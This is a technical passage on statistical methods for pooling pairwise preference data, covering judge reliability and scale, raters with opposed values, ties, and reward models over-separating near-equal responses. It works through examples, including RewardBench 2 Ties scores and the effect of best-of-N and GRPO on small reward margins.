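AIC has the same problem. If each ranking's evidence enters the log-likelihood many times over, an extra group too easily achieves the required gain of 1. Varin, Cattelan and Firth (2016), in *Statistical modelling of citation exchange between statistics journals*, made a correction for a related problem. They applied the adaptive ranking lasso to citations among 47 journals, where citations are not independent of one another either. They estimated that the counts varied 1.76 times as much as independence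 would imply, and replaced AIC with

$$\text{TIC} = -2\ell + 2\phi p,$$

where $\phi = 1.76$ and $p$ is the number of groups. An extra group then has to raise the log-likelihood by 1.76. This criterion selected 10 groups. If $\phi$ were near 10 for the merged rankings, as the rough calculation suggests, the bar would be ten times higher than the one Vana and colleagues used, and many of their 24 groups would probably merge.

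The scores are affected less than the intervals. According to *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), treating the pairs as independent works about as well as modelling the whole ranking, provided each source gives a complete order of the items it compares. With partial orders, the estimates can be inconsistent, meaning they stay wrong however much data there is. Most of the lists in Harzing's collection only sort journals into grades, so the journal scores could be inconsistent too. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) shows that suitable unequal weights for the pairs restore consistency.

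Weights can also stop long rankings from dominating. A ranking of 58 journals produces nearly nine times as many pairwise comparisons as a ranking of 20. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) divides the weight of each comparison by $k-1$ for a ranking of $k$ items, so the longer ranking gets 2.9 times the total weight of the shorter one, which matches the ratio of their lengths. These weights don't account for differences in quality between rankings.

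### Several responses to one prompt

In preference data, the items are responses, and each is compared only with other responses to the same prompt. The sources may be raters, language models acting as judges, or whole datasets. Suppose a prompt has four responses. One rater compares A with B, another compares B with C, and a model compares C with D. These three comparisons connect all four responses, so in principle the Bradley-Terry model can estimate the gap between A and D, even though they were never compared directly.

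In practice that estimate would be infinite. With four responses, Ford's condition for finite estimates requires at least four verdicts, and they must contradict one another, as when A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Sources that agree completely never produce finite estimates, no matter how many there are. The 31 journal rankings disagree enough to avoid this, though *Military Operations Research*, which only four of them include, comes fairly close, with a score of $-5.16$ and an interval from $-6.65$ to $-4.33$.

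Dependence between verdicts is a smaller problem here because the rankings are short. If a rater orders four equally good responses, treating the six resulting pairwise verdicts as independent understates the variance by a factor of $5/3$.

Selection may be a bigger problem. Some datasets, including HelpSteer3-Preference, discard pairs on which the raters disagree too much. If 60% of all raters would prefer the first response in each of many pairs, and the developers keep only pairs on which at least four of five raters agree, about 42% of the pairs survive. In the surviving pairs, 71% of the votes favour the first response, so the estimated gap rises from 0.41 to 0.89. This filter makes gaps look too large, whereas sources that publish only their favourites make them look too small. The filter also distorts the kind of close pair that a developer might want to treat as a tie.

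Choosing pairs adaptively can also distort the results. Some examiners grade essays by comparing them in pairs, with software choosing the next pair based on earlier verdicts. Jayasinghe and colleagues note that this can bias the estimates because the observations are no longer independent, and they cite a warning that it inflates the usual measure of reliability. The same problems could arise if a developer asked raters for more verdicts only on responses that had done well so far.

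Most preference datasets have just one judged pair per prompt, so no comparisons connect one pair to another and there is nothing to pool. Adding a second dataset of the same kind adds more pairs but doesn't link them to the existing ones, unless it includes one of the same responses to the same prompt. Only a reward model's shared weights can carry information from one prompt to another, and no chain of comparisons supports that information.

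A developer with the budget for a second million verdicts could spend it on the same pairs instead of new ones. Each pair would then have a record of 2–0 or 1–1. A 1–1 record gives an estimated gap of exactly zero even without a penalty, but if the second set of raters is independent of the first, a pair on which raters split 70:30 would also produce that record 42% of the time.

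## Sources that differ in reliability or in values

A single pooled fit assumes that the items have the same strengths for every source and that every source judges them with the same amount of noise. It also gives every comparison equal weight, regardless of source. The adaptive lasso changes none of this, because its penalty depends only on differences between items.

Sources of preference data, such as judges comparing answers to the same questions, can differ in at least three ways. One judge may read carelessly and often pick the worse answer, which is a difference in noise. Another may use two grades where the rest use ten, and so tie more pairs, which is a difference in scale. A third may want short answers where the rest want detail, which is a difference in values. The first two judges still provide evidence about the ranking they share with the rest, but the third provides evidence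 about a different ranking.

### A conflict reported as a tie

Suppose 100 raters want short answers and 100 want detailed ones. Answer A is short and answer B is detailed, and each rater picks the kind they want 90% of the time. Fitting each group separately gives score gaps between A and B of $+2.20$ and $-2.20$. In the pooled data A wins 100 of 200 comparisons, so the pilot gap is zero and the penalty fuses the pair at any positive $\lambda$. The final scores are tied, although raters in both groups have a firm preference.

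If 60% of the raters want short answers, A wins 58% of the time and the pooled gap is 0.32. At $\lambda = 3.84$ the penalty typically fuses the pair after 100 votes but not after 200, and neither result describes either group. The gap mostly reflects the mix of raters in the sample, so a dataset with a different mix would give a different gap even if no rater's preferences changed.

With more than two items, pooling can tie two items even when a clear majority of raters prefers one of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry preference learning combines unrecorded differences between raters by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Say 200 raters rank three answers A, B, C and another 100 rank them B, C, A, and each rater judges all three pairs. A beats B and C 200 times each, for 400 wins. B beats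 A 100 times and C 300 times, also for 400 wins. When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives equal scores to items with equal wins, so A and B tie. Yet two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, and if C were not in the data, A would lead by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

### Judges with different amounts of noise

The usual remedy for unequal noise is to give each judge $k$ a discrimination parameter $\gamma_k$:

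$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(\mu_i-\mu_j)\big), \qquad \gamma_k > 0.$$

A judge with a large $\gamma_k$ reliably picks the stronger item even when the gap in strength is small, while one with $\gamma_k$ near zero picks almost at random. Doubling every strength and halving every $\gamma_k$ changes no probability, so analysts have to fix the scale, for example by making the logarithms of the $\gamma_k$ sum to zero. The fit gives a high $\gamma_k$ to judges whose verdicts agree with the ranking implied by all the verdicts, so it doesn't require known correct answers.

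Ignoring differences in reliability can create ties. If a careful judge has $\gamma = 2$, a careless one has $\gamma = 0.2$, and the true gap is 0.5, the careful judge picks the better answer 73% of the time and the careless judge 52.5%. After 100 verdicts from the careful judge, the pair typically fuses only if $\lambda$ is at least 23. Adding 800 verdicts from the careless judge lowers that threshold to about 8. At $\lambda = 10$, the pooled fit therefore separates the pair when it has only the careful judge's verdicts, but fuses it once the careless judge's are added. A fit with the right $\gamma_k$ would avoid this because, near an even match, the information in a verdict grows with $\gamma_k^2$, so one careful verdict counts as much as 100 careless ones.

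Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, tested this model with language models as judges. In their simulations, the 95% intervals from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit contained the true scores less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates. The judge-aware model's intervals contained the true scores close to 95% of the time.

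They then had ten language models judge conversations from Chatbot Arena. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first. GPT-4 had trailed Claude-v1 by 0.164 and now led by 0.003, with intervals more than 0.4 wide. An adaptive lasso on the weighted fit would fuse those two at a very small penalty, so allowing for noise can also change which items look tied.

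Another of their tests is less convincing because the reference ranking came from the weighted model itself, fitted to more data. With six weak judges and two strong ones, the weights raised the rank correlation with that ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. Xu and colleagues also use half-win coding, so a judge that reports ties on close pairs gets about the same $\gamma_k$ as one that flips a coin on them.

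Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the same formula with $1/\sigma_k$ in place of $\gamma_k$, and fit it to the probabilities that language models assign to each answer being better. They show that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the judges' probabilities gives the same scores as averaging the probabilities first, so pooling alone cannot give any judge less weight. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores, eight small open models reached an average rank correlation with the human scores of 0.494 when pooled equally and 0.505 with the judge parameters. The best judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 alone, so the weights mainly undid the harm from weaker judges. However, identifying the best judge required human scores.

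The estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.72 with each judge's agreement with people and at 0.90 with how rarely its preferences formed cycles, so they seem to measure self-consistency more than accuracy.

### Judges with different scales

A coarse grading scale produces ties that have little to do with how similar the items are. Suppose one judge compares A and B 20 times and picks A 16 times, while another can grade answers only as "good" or "bad" and grades both as good all 20 times. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, A has 26 wins in 40 comparisons, and the gap between the Bradley-Terry scores of A and B falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The Danish ministry's two-grade list has the same effect in the journal ranking.

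Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, separates scale from noise by giving each judge its own thresholds as well as its own discrimination. The probability that judge $k$ gives item $i$ a grade of at least $g$ is

$$P(Y_{ik} \ge g) = \sigma(\gamma_k\mu_i - \beta_{kg}).$$

A lenient judge has low thresholds $\beta_{kg}$, and a judge that rarely uses the middle grades has thresholds close together. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings on SummEval, the dialogue dataset Topical-Chat, and the translation dataset WMT22.

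| Rank correlation with people | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the judges' ratings | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.435 |
| Separate thresholds and discrimination | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.439 |

Allowing for noise helped more than allowing for scale, though neither helped much. When Ahn turned the ratings into pairwise verdicts, adding a discrimination parameter to the Bradley-Terry model raised the correlation on SummEval and Topical-Chat by about 0.015 but lowered it on WMT22 from 0.359 to 0.349. Averaging the ratings gave 0.434 on WMT22, so converting them to wins and losses lowered the correlation there by far more than any weighting could recover.

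Human raters also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries score responses from 0 to 100. Raj models rater $j$'s score as $a_j r + b_j$ plus noise, where $r$ is the output of a shared reward model, and pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the average, more strongly for raters with few ratings. This lowered the typical error in predicting scores from 25.5 points to 23.3. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because the offset $b_j$ cancels when one rater compares two responses, and a positive slope changes the size of a reward margin but not its direction. The correction therefore cannot make two unequal rewards equal.

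### When a minority looks like noise

A discrimination parameter cannot represent opposed values, because $\gamma_k$ has to be positive. Suppose 60 raters prefer short answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. Each rater compares many pairs of one short and one detailed answer, and picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time. The likelihood is highest when $\gamma_k$ is near zero for the 40. The model then predicts that the majority will pick the short answer 90% of the time, which is right, and that the minority will pick it 50% of the time, when they pick it only 10% of the time. Ordinary pooling would give a small preference for short answers. Adding $\gamma_k$ gives a strong one and treats the minority's choices as noise, though they are as consistent as the majority's.

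Both papers on judge reliability acknowledge part of this problem. Xu and colleagues warn that $\gamma_k$ measures agreement with the fitted ranking rather than correctness. Qian and colleagues note that without known correct answers, one cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

Allowing negative weights solves the problem in simple cases. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 60 users with different tastes, some of them opposed. They represented each response as a vector from a frozen reward model, then fitted one direction shared by all users and a weight for each user. The fitted model predicted 89% of new choices correctly when the weights could take either sign, but only 51%, about the same as guessing, when they could not be negative.

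### Strengths that depend on the rater

Schauberger and Tutz (2017), in *Subject-specific modelling of paired comparison data*, let the strengths vary with known characteristics of the rater, such as age or gender. Their method is available as the software package BTLLasso. For a rater $i$ with characteristics $x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ip}$, item $r$ has the strength

$$\mu_{ir} = \beta_{r0} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij}\beta_{rj}.$$

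Here $\beta_{r0}$ is the item's general strength and $\beta_{rj}$ is the effect of characteristic $j$ on it. The differences $\mu_{ir}-\mu_{is}$ then go into a Bradley-Terry model with cutpoints for graded answers. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{r<s} w_{rsj}\,|\beta_{rj}-\beta_{sj}|,$$

with the same kind of weights as the adaptive ranking lasso. But this penalty acts on something else. It makes the effects of a characteristic equal, and leaves the general strengths alone. When all items share the same effect for some characteristic, that characteristic drops out of the model.

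Schauberger and Tutz applied the method to a survey before the 2013 German election, in which 1,921 people rated up to five parties. They turned the ratings into 18,919 comparisons on a five-level scale and considered eight voter characteristics, all of which remained in the model when $\lambda$ was chosen by cross-validation. A large enough $\lambda$ would have removed every characteristic, so letting the parties' strengths vary between voters improved the predictions.

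The penalty gave the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Free Democrats (FDP) the same East-West effect, $-0.23$. Their general strengths are 0.46 and $-0.46$, so the parties are far from tied. The fused effects mean only that living in the East rather than the West shifts support for both parties equally.

The two strongest parties look much more like a tie. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) have a general strength of 0.54 and the SPD 0.46, so an adaptive ranking lasso without rater characteristics would probably fuse them early. But regular attendance at religious services raises the CDU/CSU's strength by 0.89 and lowers the SPD's by 0.14, which multiplies the odds of preferring the CDU/CSU over the SPD by $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$. The near-tie is partly an average over voters who disagree, and BTLLasso shows which voter characteristics are associated with that disagreement.

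The method needs a small set of items that many people judge, and a record of those people's characteristics. With eight characteristics, each item has nine coefficients, which is manageable for five parties but not for a million responses. The recorded characteristics must also be the relevant ones. Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained how PRISM raters used the scale. The only reliable link was between gender and the offset, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. Values may be more closely related to such characteristics than use of the scale is, but developers cannot assume this.

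### Separate rewards for different people

An alternative is to learn each person's values from their past choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes two common versions, one that sorts raters into clusters with a reward function each and one that gives every rater their own. Eldagla and colleagues take the individual approach and write the reward of user $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u),$$

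where $e(x,y)$ is the list of numbers that represents the response, the columns of $V$ are a few shared directions, $\bar w$ holds the population's weights and $\delta_u$ is the user's departure from them. A ridge penalty keeps the departures small. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero gives an ordinary pooled reward model, so one can measure exactly what the personal terms add.

The personal terms made almost no difference to accuracy on real people. Eldagla and colleagues tested them on 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. Removing the terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neither restricting the test to the users with the most data nor removing the penalty on $\delta_u$ helped. PRISM, which has much less data per person, gave the same result. However, when the researchers planted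 an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong personal differences of the right form.

These results are hard to reconcile with how often raters disagree. Perhaps a rater's past disagreements do little to predict the next one, or perhaps personal tastes are too subtle for a linear function of a frozen model's output to capture. In either case, these personal terms would not help a developer tell a conflict from a tie.

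Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They compute the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses for 550,000 pairs, and extract the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction serves as a reward function, and five examples from a new "user" determine how to weight the top 100. On a test of specific preferences, accuracy rose from 71% with a single reward to 90% for one base model, and from 84% to 93% for another.

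But the "users" in this test are criteria such as humour and scientific rigour, which are far more consistent than people. With the first base model, 100 random directions weighted the same way also reached 85%, so most of that gain came from adapting to the examples rather than from the directions.

Two responses can be tied across a pooled population even when every user prefers one of them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) consists of pairs whose responses have the same general quality and differ only in how well they meet one user's needs, and current reward models struggle with it. A penalty that fused the two responses' scores would accurately describe their general quality but discard the only difference the user cares about.

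### How reward modelling pools datasets now

Developers usually pool preference datasets by adding up their losses. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) describes two common ways to weight these losses for DPO. Uniform weighting counts every comparison once, so large datasets dominate. Normalised weighting divides each dataset's loss by its size, so every dataset counts equally. *AutoMixAlign* instead adjusts the mixture to balance performance across tasks. All three methods weight whole datasets, so they do not separate careful from careless raters within a dataset.

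A reward model could include judge-specific discrimination by replacing the margin $\Delta$ in the loss with $\gamma_k\Delta$. The same judge may appear in thousands of comparisons, so $\gamma_k$ should be much easier to estimate than the strength of any single response. This approach requires a record of who made each judgement, and it would still treat the preferences of a consistent minority as noise.

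In the RewardBench 2 experiments, Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu mixture (270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o), the Skywork mixture (80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets) and a plain pooling of the two. The scores below are from the best training run for each. The Ties subset has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model scores higher on it for separating right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates the right ones from each other.

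| Base model | Average: Tulu | Average: Skywork | Average: both | Ties: Tulu | Ties: Skywork | Ties: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 49.1 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 51.2 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |

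The combination beat either mixture alone for all five base models, both on average and on Ties. The models therefore got better at handling equally good answers with no fusing penalty. Part of the gain may come from more data, since Malik and colleagues found that training on subsamples of the mixtures made the models worse. But size doesn't explain everything, because Skywork alone beat the much larger Tulu mixture on average for every base model.

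Pooling also lowered scores on Focus, the subset that tests whether a response stays on topic. Skywork alone beat the combination there for all five base models, by 1.5 to 4.8 points. Tulu supplies 77% of the comparisons in the combined data, so uniform weighting may have diluted Skywork's advantage on this subset. Malik and colleagues did not test other weights.

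## Why reward models separate near-equal responses, and how this is measured

Over-separation means giving near-equal responses a reward margin comparable to that of clearly unequal ones. Forced choices are a common but only partly correct explanation. Most preference datasets don't let raters say that two responses are equally good, so a rater who sees no difference still has to pick one. When data are scarce, the reward model can learn a difference from these picks that isn't there, but when data are plentiful, forced choices make the fitted margins smaller if raters who see no difference choose at random.

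### Forced choices with unlimited data

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens when raters follow the Rao-Kupper model. Write $\theta = e^{\alpha}$ for the model's tie threshold on the odds scale. If a rater who would have called a tie flips a coin instead, the probability of picking A is

$$q = P(A \succ B) + \tfrac12 P(\text{tie}).$$

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible Bradley-Terry model reproduces $q$ exactly, so its margin is $\hat d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Substituting the Rao-Kupper probabilities gives

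$$\hat d = d + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}.$$

At $d = 0$ the fraction equals one, so equal responses get equal rewards. For positive $d$ the fraction is less than one and the fitted margin is too small, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$.

When $\theta = 3$, equal responses tie half the time. If the true margin is 1, the rater prefers A 47.5% of the time and B 10.9%, and otherwise sees a tie. Breaking ties by coin flip raises A's share to 68.3%, so the fitted margin is $\log(0.683/0.317) \approx 0.77$. Under Davidson's model, if equal responses again tie half the time, the fitted margin after coin flips is always half the true margin.

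| True margin | Fitted margin, Rao-Kupper ($\theta = 3$) | Fitted margin, Davidson (equal responses tie half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 1.50 |

The margins of near-equal pairs don't grow relative to those of clear pairs either. Under Rao-Kupper, the largest margin in the table is 15 times the smallest nonzero one before the forced choices and 17 times afterwards.

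Liu and colleagues consider the shrinkage a problem and add an offset to the loss to correct it. They tested this by training a very small language model with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Test accuracy rose from 53% without the offset to 60% with $\theta = 5$. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, and the bias never changes that. The gain probably comes from some other effect of the offset on training.

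The theorem depends on raters breaking ties by coin flip. Suppose equal responses tie half the time, and raters who see a tie pick the longer response 70% of the time. The longer response then wins 60% of all comparisons, and the fitted margin is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ however much data there is. If raters always broke ties in favour of the shorter response, as in the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, the margin would be 1.10. In such cases the common explanation is correct. A tendency to pick the first response would not create such a margin, provided that the order is random.

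### Half a win or a coin flip

Counting each recorded tie as half a win for each response leads to the same margins as having raters flip a coin, so it shrinks true margins just as much. A coin flip adds $\log\sigma(d)$ to the log-likelihood half the time and $\log\sigma(-d)$ the other half, which averages to exactly what half-win coding adds for a tie. The two methods therefore have the same expected log-likelihood.

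What half-win coding removes is noise. A forced choice gives A either one win or none, with variance $q(1-q)$. Half-win coding also allows a result of one half, and this reduces the variance to

$$q(1-q) - \tfrac14 P(\text{tie}).$$

For equal responses that tie half the time, recording ties as half-wins instead of forcing a choice lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.125. A thousand judgements with half-wins are then as informative as two thousand forced choices. For the pair with a true margin of 1, the reduction is nearly as large, from 0.216 to 0.113.

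Counting a tie as half a win for each response differs most from forcing a choice when each pair has a single judgement. A network that fits a half-win perfectly gives both responses the same reward, but with a forced choice the training loss always falls as the chosen response's reward rises further above the other's.

### How a network learns the coin flips

The loss for a forced choice is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. If a network could adjust one pair's margin without affecting any other, gradient descent at a constant learning rate would keep widening it, though more and more slowly. Every tenfold increase in training would add about 2.3 to the margin, regardless of the quality of the responses.

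Annotators are much less certain than such margins imply. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of only about 63% between annotators on HH-RLHF. If all pairs were alike and annotators judged independently, that would correspond to a 75:25 preference and a margin of 1.1, whereas a margin of 3 implies a 95:5 preference.

The false margins spread from the training data to new responses because the network computes rewards from the text, and near-equal responses still differ in incidental ways, such as length or opening phrase. Suppose that in 20 near-equal pairs, one response contains a bulleted list and the other does not. If the labels are coin flips, there is a 26% chance that either the responses with lists or those without win at least 13 times. If the lists win 13–7, a model that fits this record gives them a reward advantage of $\log(13/7) \approx 0.62$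 and applies it to every new pair in which only one response has a list.

With many features these accidents add up. For a linear reward model trained on $n$ near-equal pairs with $p$ incidental features, the typical false margin on a new pair is about

$$2\sqrt{p/n},$$

as long as $p$ is much smaller than $n$. With 10,000 pairs and 100 features this gives 0.2. If half the judgements are really ties, half-win coding lowers it to 0.14. Once there are more than about half as many features as pairs, a linear model can usually fit even random labels perfectly, and the margins can grow without limit. Reward models have far more parameters than training pairs, but pretraining, early stopping and shared weights restrain them, so the formula is a guide to the mechanism and not a prediction of actual margins.

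More data reduces this kind of error, but another kind can remain. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reward models learn both real differences in usefulness and artefacts of the ratings. For example, if longer answers usually win because they contain more information, a model may learn to reward length itself. It will then give different scores to two equally good answers of different lengths. Correcting this would require near-equal pairs that differ in length, because adding more pairs of clearly unequal quality would reinforce the error.

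### Margins on real responses

The margin between the same two responses can vary between training runs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), whose results Liu and colleagues quote, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and compared their margins. One prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. The ten margins have a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.22. For two answers about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, the margins have a mean of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

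A typical model in the ensemble thus preferred one of the *Oliver Twist* answers by about 59% to 41%, and another training run could easily have preferred the other. These margins are arbitrary but not very large. But the comparison may understate the problem, because models trained on the same labels can all learn the same accidental preference, which would not show up in the spread between them.

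Liu and colleagues conclude that many pairs in the dataset are close to ties, citing the 83.6% of pairs with mean margins between $-0.6$ and 2.94. That range is too wide to support the conclusion. A margin of 2.94 corresponds to a 95% preference, so the figure doesn't show how many pairs lie near zero.

Viswanathan and colleagues give a much more extreme example. They asked two reward models to score eight answers, six of them correct, to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". An early Skywork reward model gave $-1.3$ to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and $-19.3$ to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Read as log-odds, that margin of 18 means that raters would prefer Djokovic by about 66 million to one. Some preference would be reasonable, because someone asking this may well have the singles in mind, but not one nearly that large. The model also scored Jack Sock,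 who didn't win, higher than Farah, at $-18.8$.

The same model scored the correct answer higher in 11 of the 12 pairs that contained one correct and one incorrect name, so it would do well on this prompt in an ordinary accuracy test. But when two answers were equally good or equally bad, it scored them within 3 points of each other in only a quarter of pairs.

Viswanathan and colleagues show that a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still over-separate responses. In their setup, quality comes in whole steps, each worth $s$ points of reward, and incidental features add an error anywhere between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. This error never reverses the order of two responses of different quality, but it almost always gives two responses of the same quality different rewards.

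One could treat all margins below some tolerance as ties. If the tolerance is a fraction $\epsilon$ of a step, the share of equal pairs that count as ties is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$, and the share of pairs one step apart that stay separate is $1-\epsilon^2/2$. The average of the two is highest at $\epsilon = 2/3$, where the tolerance ties 89% of the equal pairs but also 22% of the pairs one step apart. Accuracy was perfect without the tolerance, so these mistakes come from using a single cut-off on pairwise margins. How many there are depends on the size of the errors in the rewards, and noisier rewards would make the trade-off worse.

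### The Ties subset

RewardBench 2 tests for over-separation with its Ties subset. Malik and colleagues wrote the subset's 102 prompts and answers with help from AI models and checked them by hand. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, the score combines accuracy, weighted 0.6, with a comparison of margins, weighted 0.4.

Write $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ for the highest and lowest rewards among the correct answers, and $w_{\max}$ for the highest reward among the incorrect ones. If the margin between correct and incorrect answers means the distance between the closest two, the score for one prompt is

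$$0.6\cdot\mathbf 1[c_{\min} > w_{\max}] + 0.4\cdot\mathbf 1[c_{\min}-w_{\max} > c_{\max}-c_{\min}],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose "red", "green" and "violet" score 4, 3.5 and 3 as colours of the rainbow, and the best wrong answer scores 1. The gap of 2 exceeds the spread of 1, so the model gets full marks. If the three colours score 6, 4 and 2 instead, the spread is 4 and the gap only 1, and the model gets 0.6. The early Skywork model would get nothing for its Wimbledon answers.

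A model can get full marks even if its rewards for correct answers are far from tied. With a gap of 2, the rewards for two correct colours could differ by 1.9, which means an 87% preference for one over the other. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also leave the score unchanged, although it would change reinforcement learning a great deal if $\beta$ stayed the same.

The scores below date from 2025. LMUnit is a language model acting as judge, and the other four are reward models.

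| Model | Average over all subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |

The best model overall was not the best on Ties. It is hard to tell from a Ties score how often a model over-separates near-equal responses. A model can pass the margin test on a prompt only if it also passes the accuracy test, so with these weights a score of 81.2 means the spread was smaller than the gap on between 53% and 81% of prompts. For the smaller Skywork model, which scored 67.4, the range is from about a fifth to two thirds.

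The Skywork models in the table all use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss does not explain the 14-point difference between the best and the worst of them. The starting model seems to matter a lot. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined preference data, and the one built on the base version of Llama 8B scored 54.1 on Ties, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 76.4. For Qwen 7B, the scores were 71.1 and 87.6. The average over all subsets rose by only 8 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen. If the starting model can already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the reward model may rely less on incidental features, although better accuracy alone would also raise the Ties score.

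If memorised label noise were the main cause of low Ties scores, more passes through the training data should lower them further. Malik and colleagues trained for one, two and three passes. With the Tulu data and a moderate learning rate, the Ties score rose from 51.7 to 56.1 and then 58.2. With a learning rate about seven times higher, it fell from 40.3 to 35.8 and then 31.1. Two passes were best in two further tests, one with the Skywork data and one with Qwen as the starting model. The decline at the high learning rate is consistent with memorised noise, but the average over all subsets also fell, so the model may have become worse at everything. The results at ordinary settings give little support to the finite-data explanation, perhaps because most Ties points are for accuracy and the models were still learning which answers are right.

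### Tests that count a tie as a mistake

Some newer evaluations leave out the Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also drops it, and counts any tie for first place on the other subsets as an error. That rule makes sense because each prompt in those subsets has only one correct response, but a developer who selects judges this way has no reason to prefer a judge that recognises equally good answers.

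*Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that written criteria raised the Ties score of a judge based on Qwen3-32B from 56.86% to 82.35%. These percentages match whole numbers of prompts (58 and 84 out of 102), which suggests that the evaluation marked each prompt as right or wrong. If so, they are not comparable with the scores in the table. The paper also credits the criteria with helping the judge make "decisive judgments" in ambiguous cases, which is almost the opposite of what the Ties subset was meant to reward.

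*IdeaReward* (2026) treats a low rate of ties as an advantage in itself. It compares 21 systems that score research ideas one at a time. Judges limited to whole-number ratings often gave two ideas the same score in more than 40–60% of comparisons, while the paper's own reward models did so in at most 1.14%. The coarse scale may well explain many of the judges' ties, but research ideas can also be about equally promising, and a model that almost never ties will separate those too.

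### What optimisation does with a false margin

Best-of-$N$ sampling can turn even a tiny margin into a strong preference. Suppose a language model names each of the seven colours of the rainbow equally often, and the reward model slightly favours "green". At least one of 16 samples will be "green" about 92% of the time, and best-of-16 will then pick it, whether the margin is 2 or 0.002. With a single sample, the user would get "green" about 14% of the time.

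In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the size of the margin affects how strongly the language model comes to favour one response. At $\beta = 0.05$, an advantage of 0.1 for "green" raises its probability in the exact solution from 14% to 55%, and an advantage of 0.3 raises it to 98.5%. The language model's answers become less varied without becoming more correct. Malik and colleagues designed the margin test with this in mind. It checks that the incentive to be correct is stronger than the incentive to favour one correct answer over the others.

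Shrinking all the margins does not always help. Many algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, and some, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divide by the group's standard deviation. Four equally good responses with rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 then get adjusted values of $-1.34$, $-0.45$, 0.45 and 1.34, and rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same values. If all four rewards were exactly equal, training would not favour any of the responses, which shrinking the margins alone cannot achieve with this kind of algorithm.

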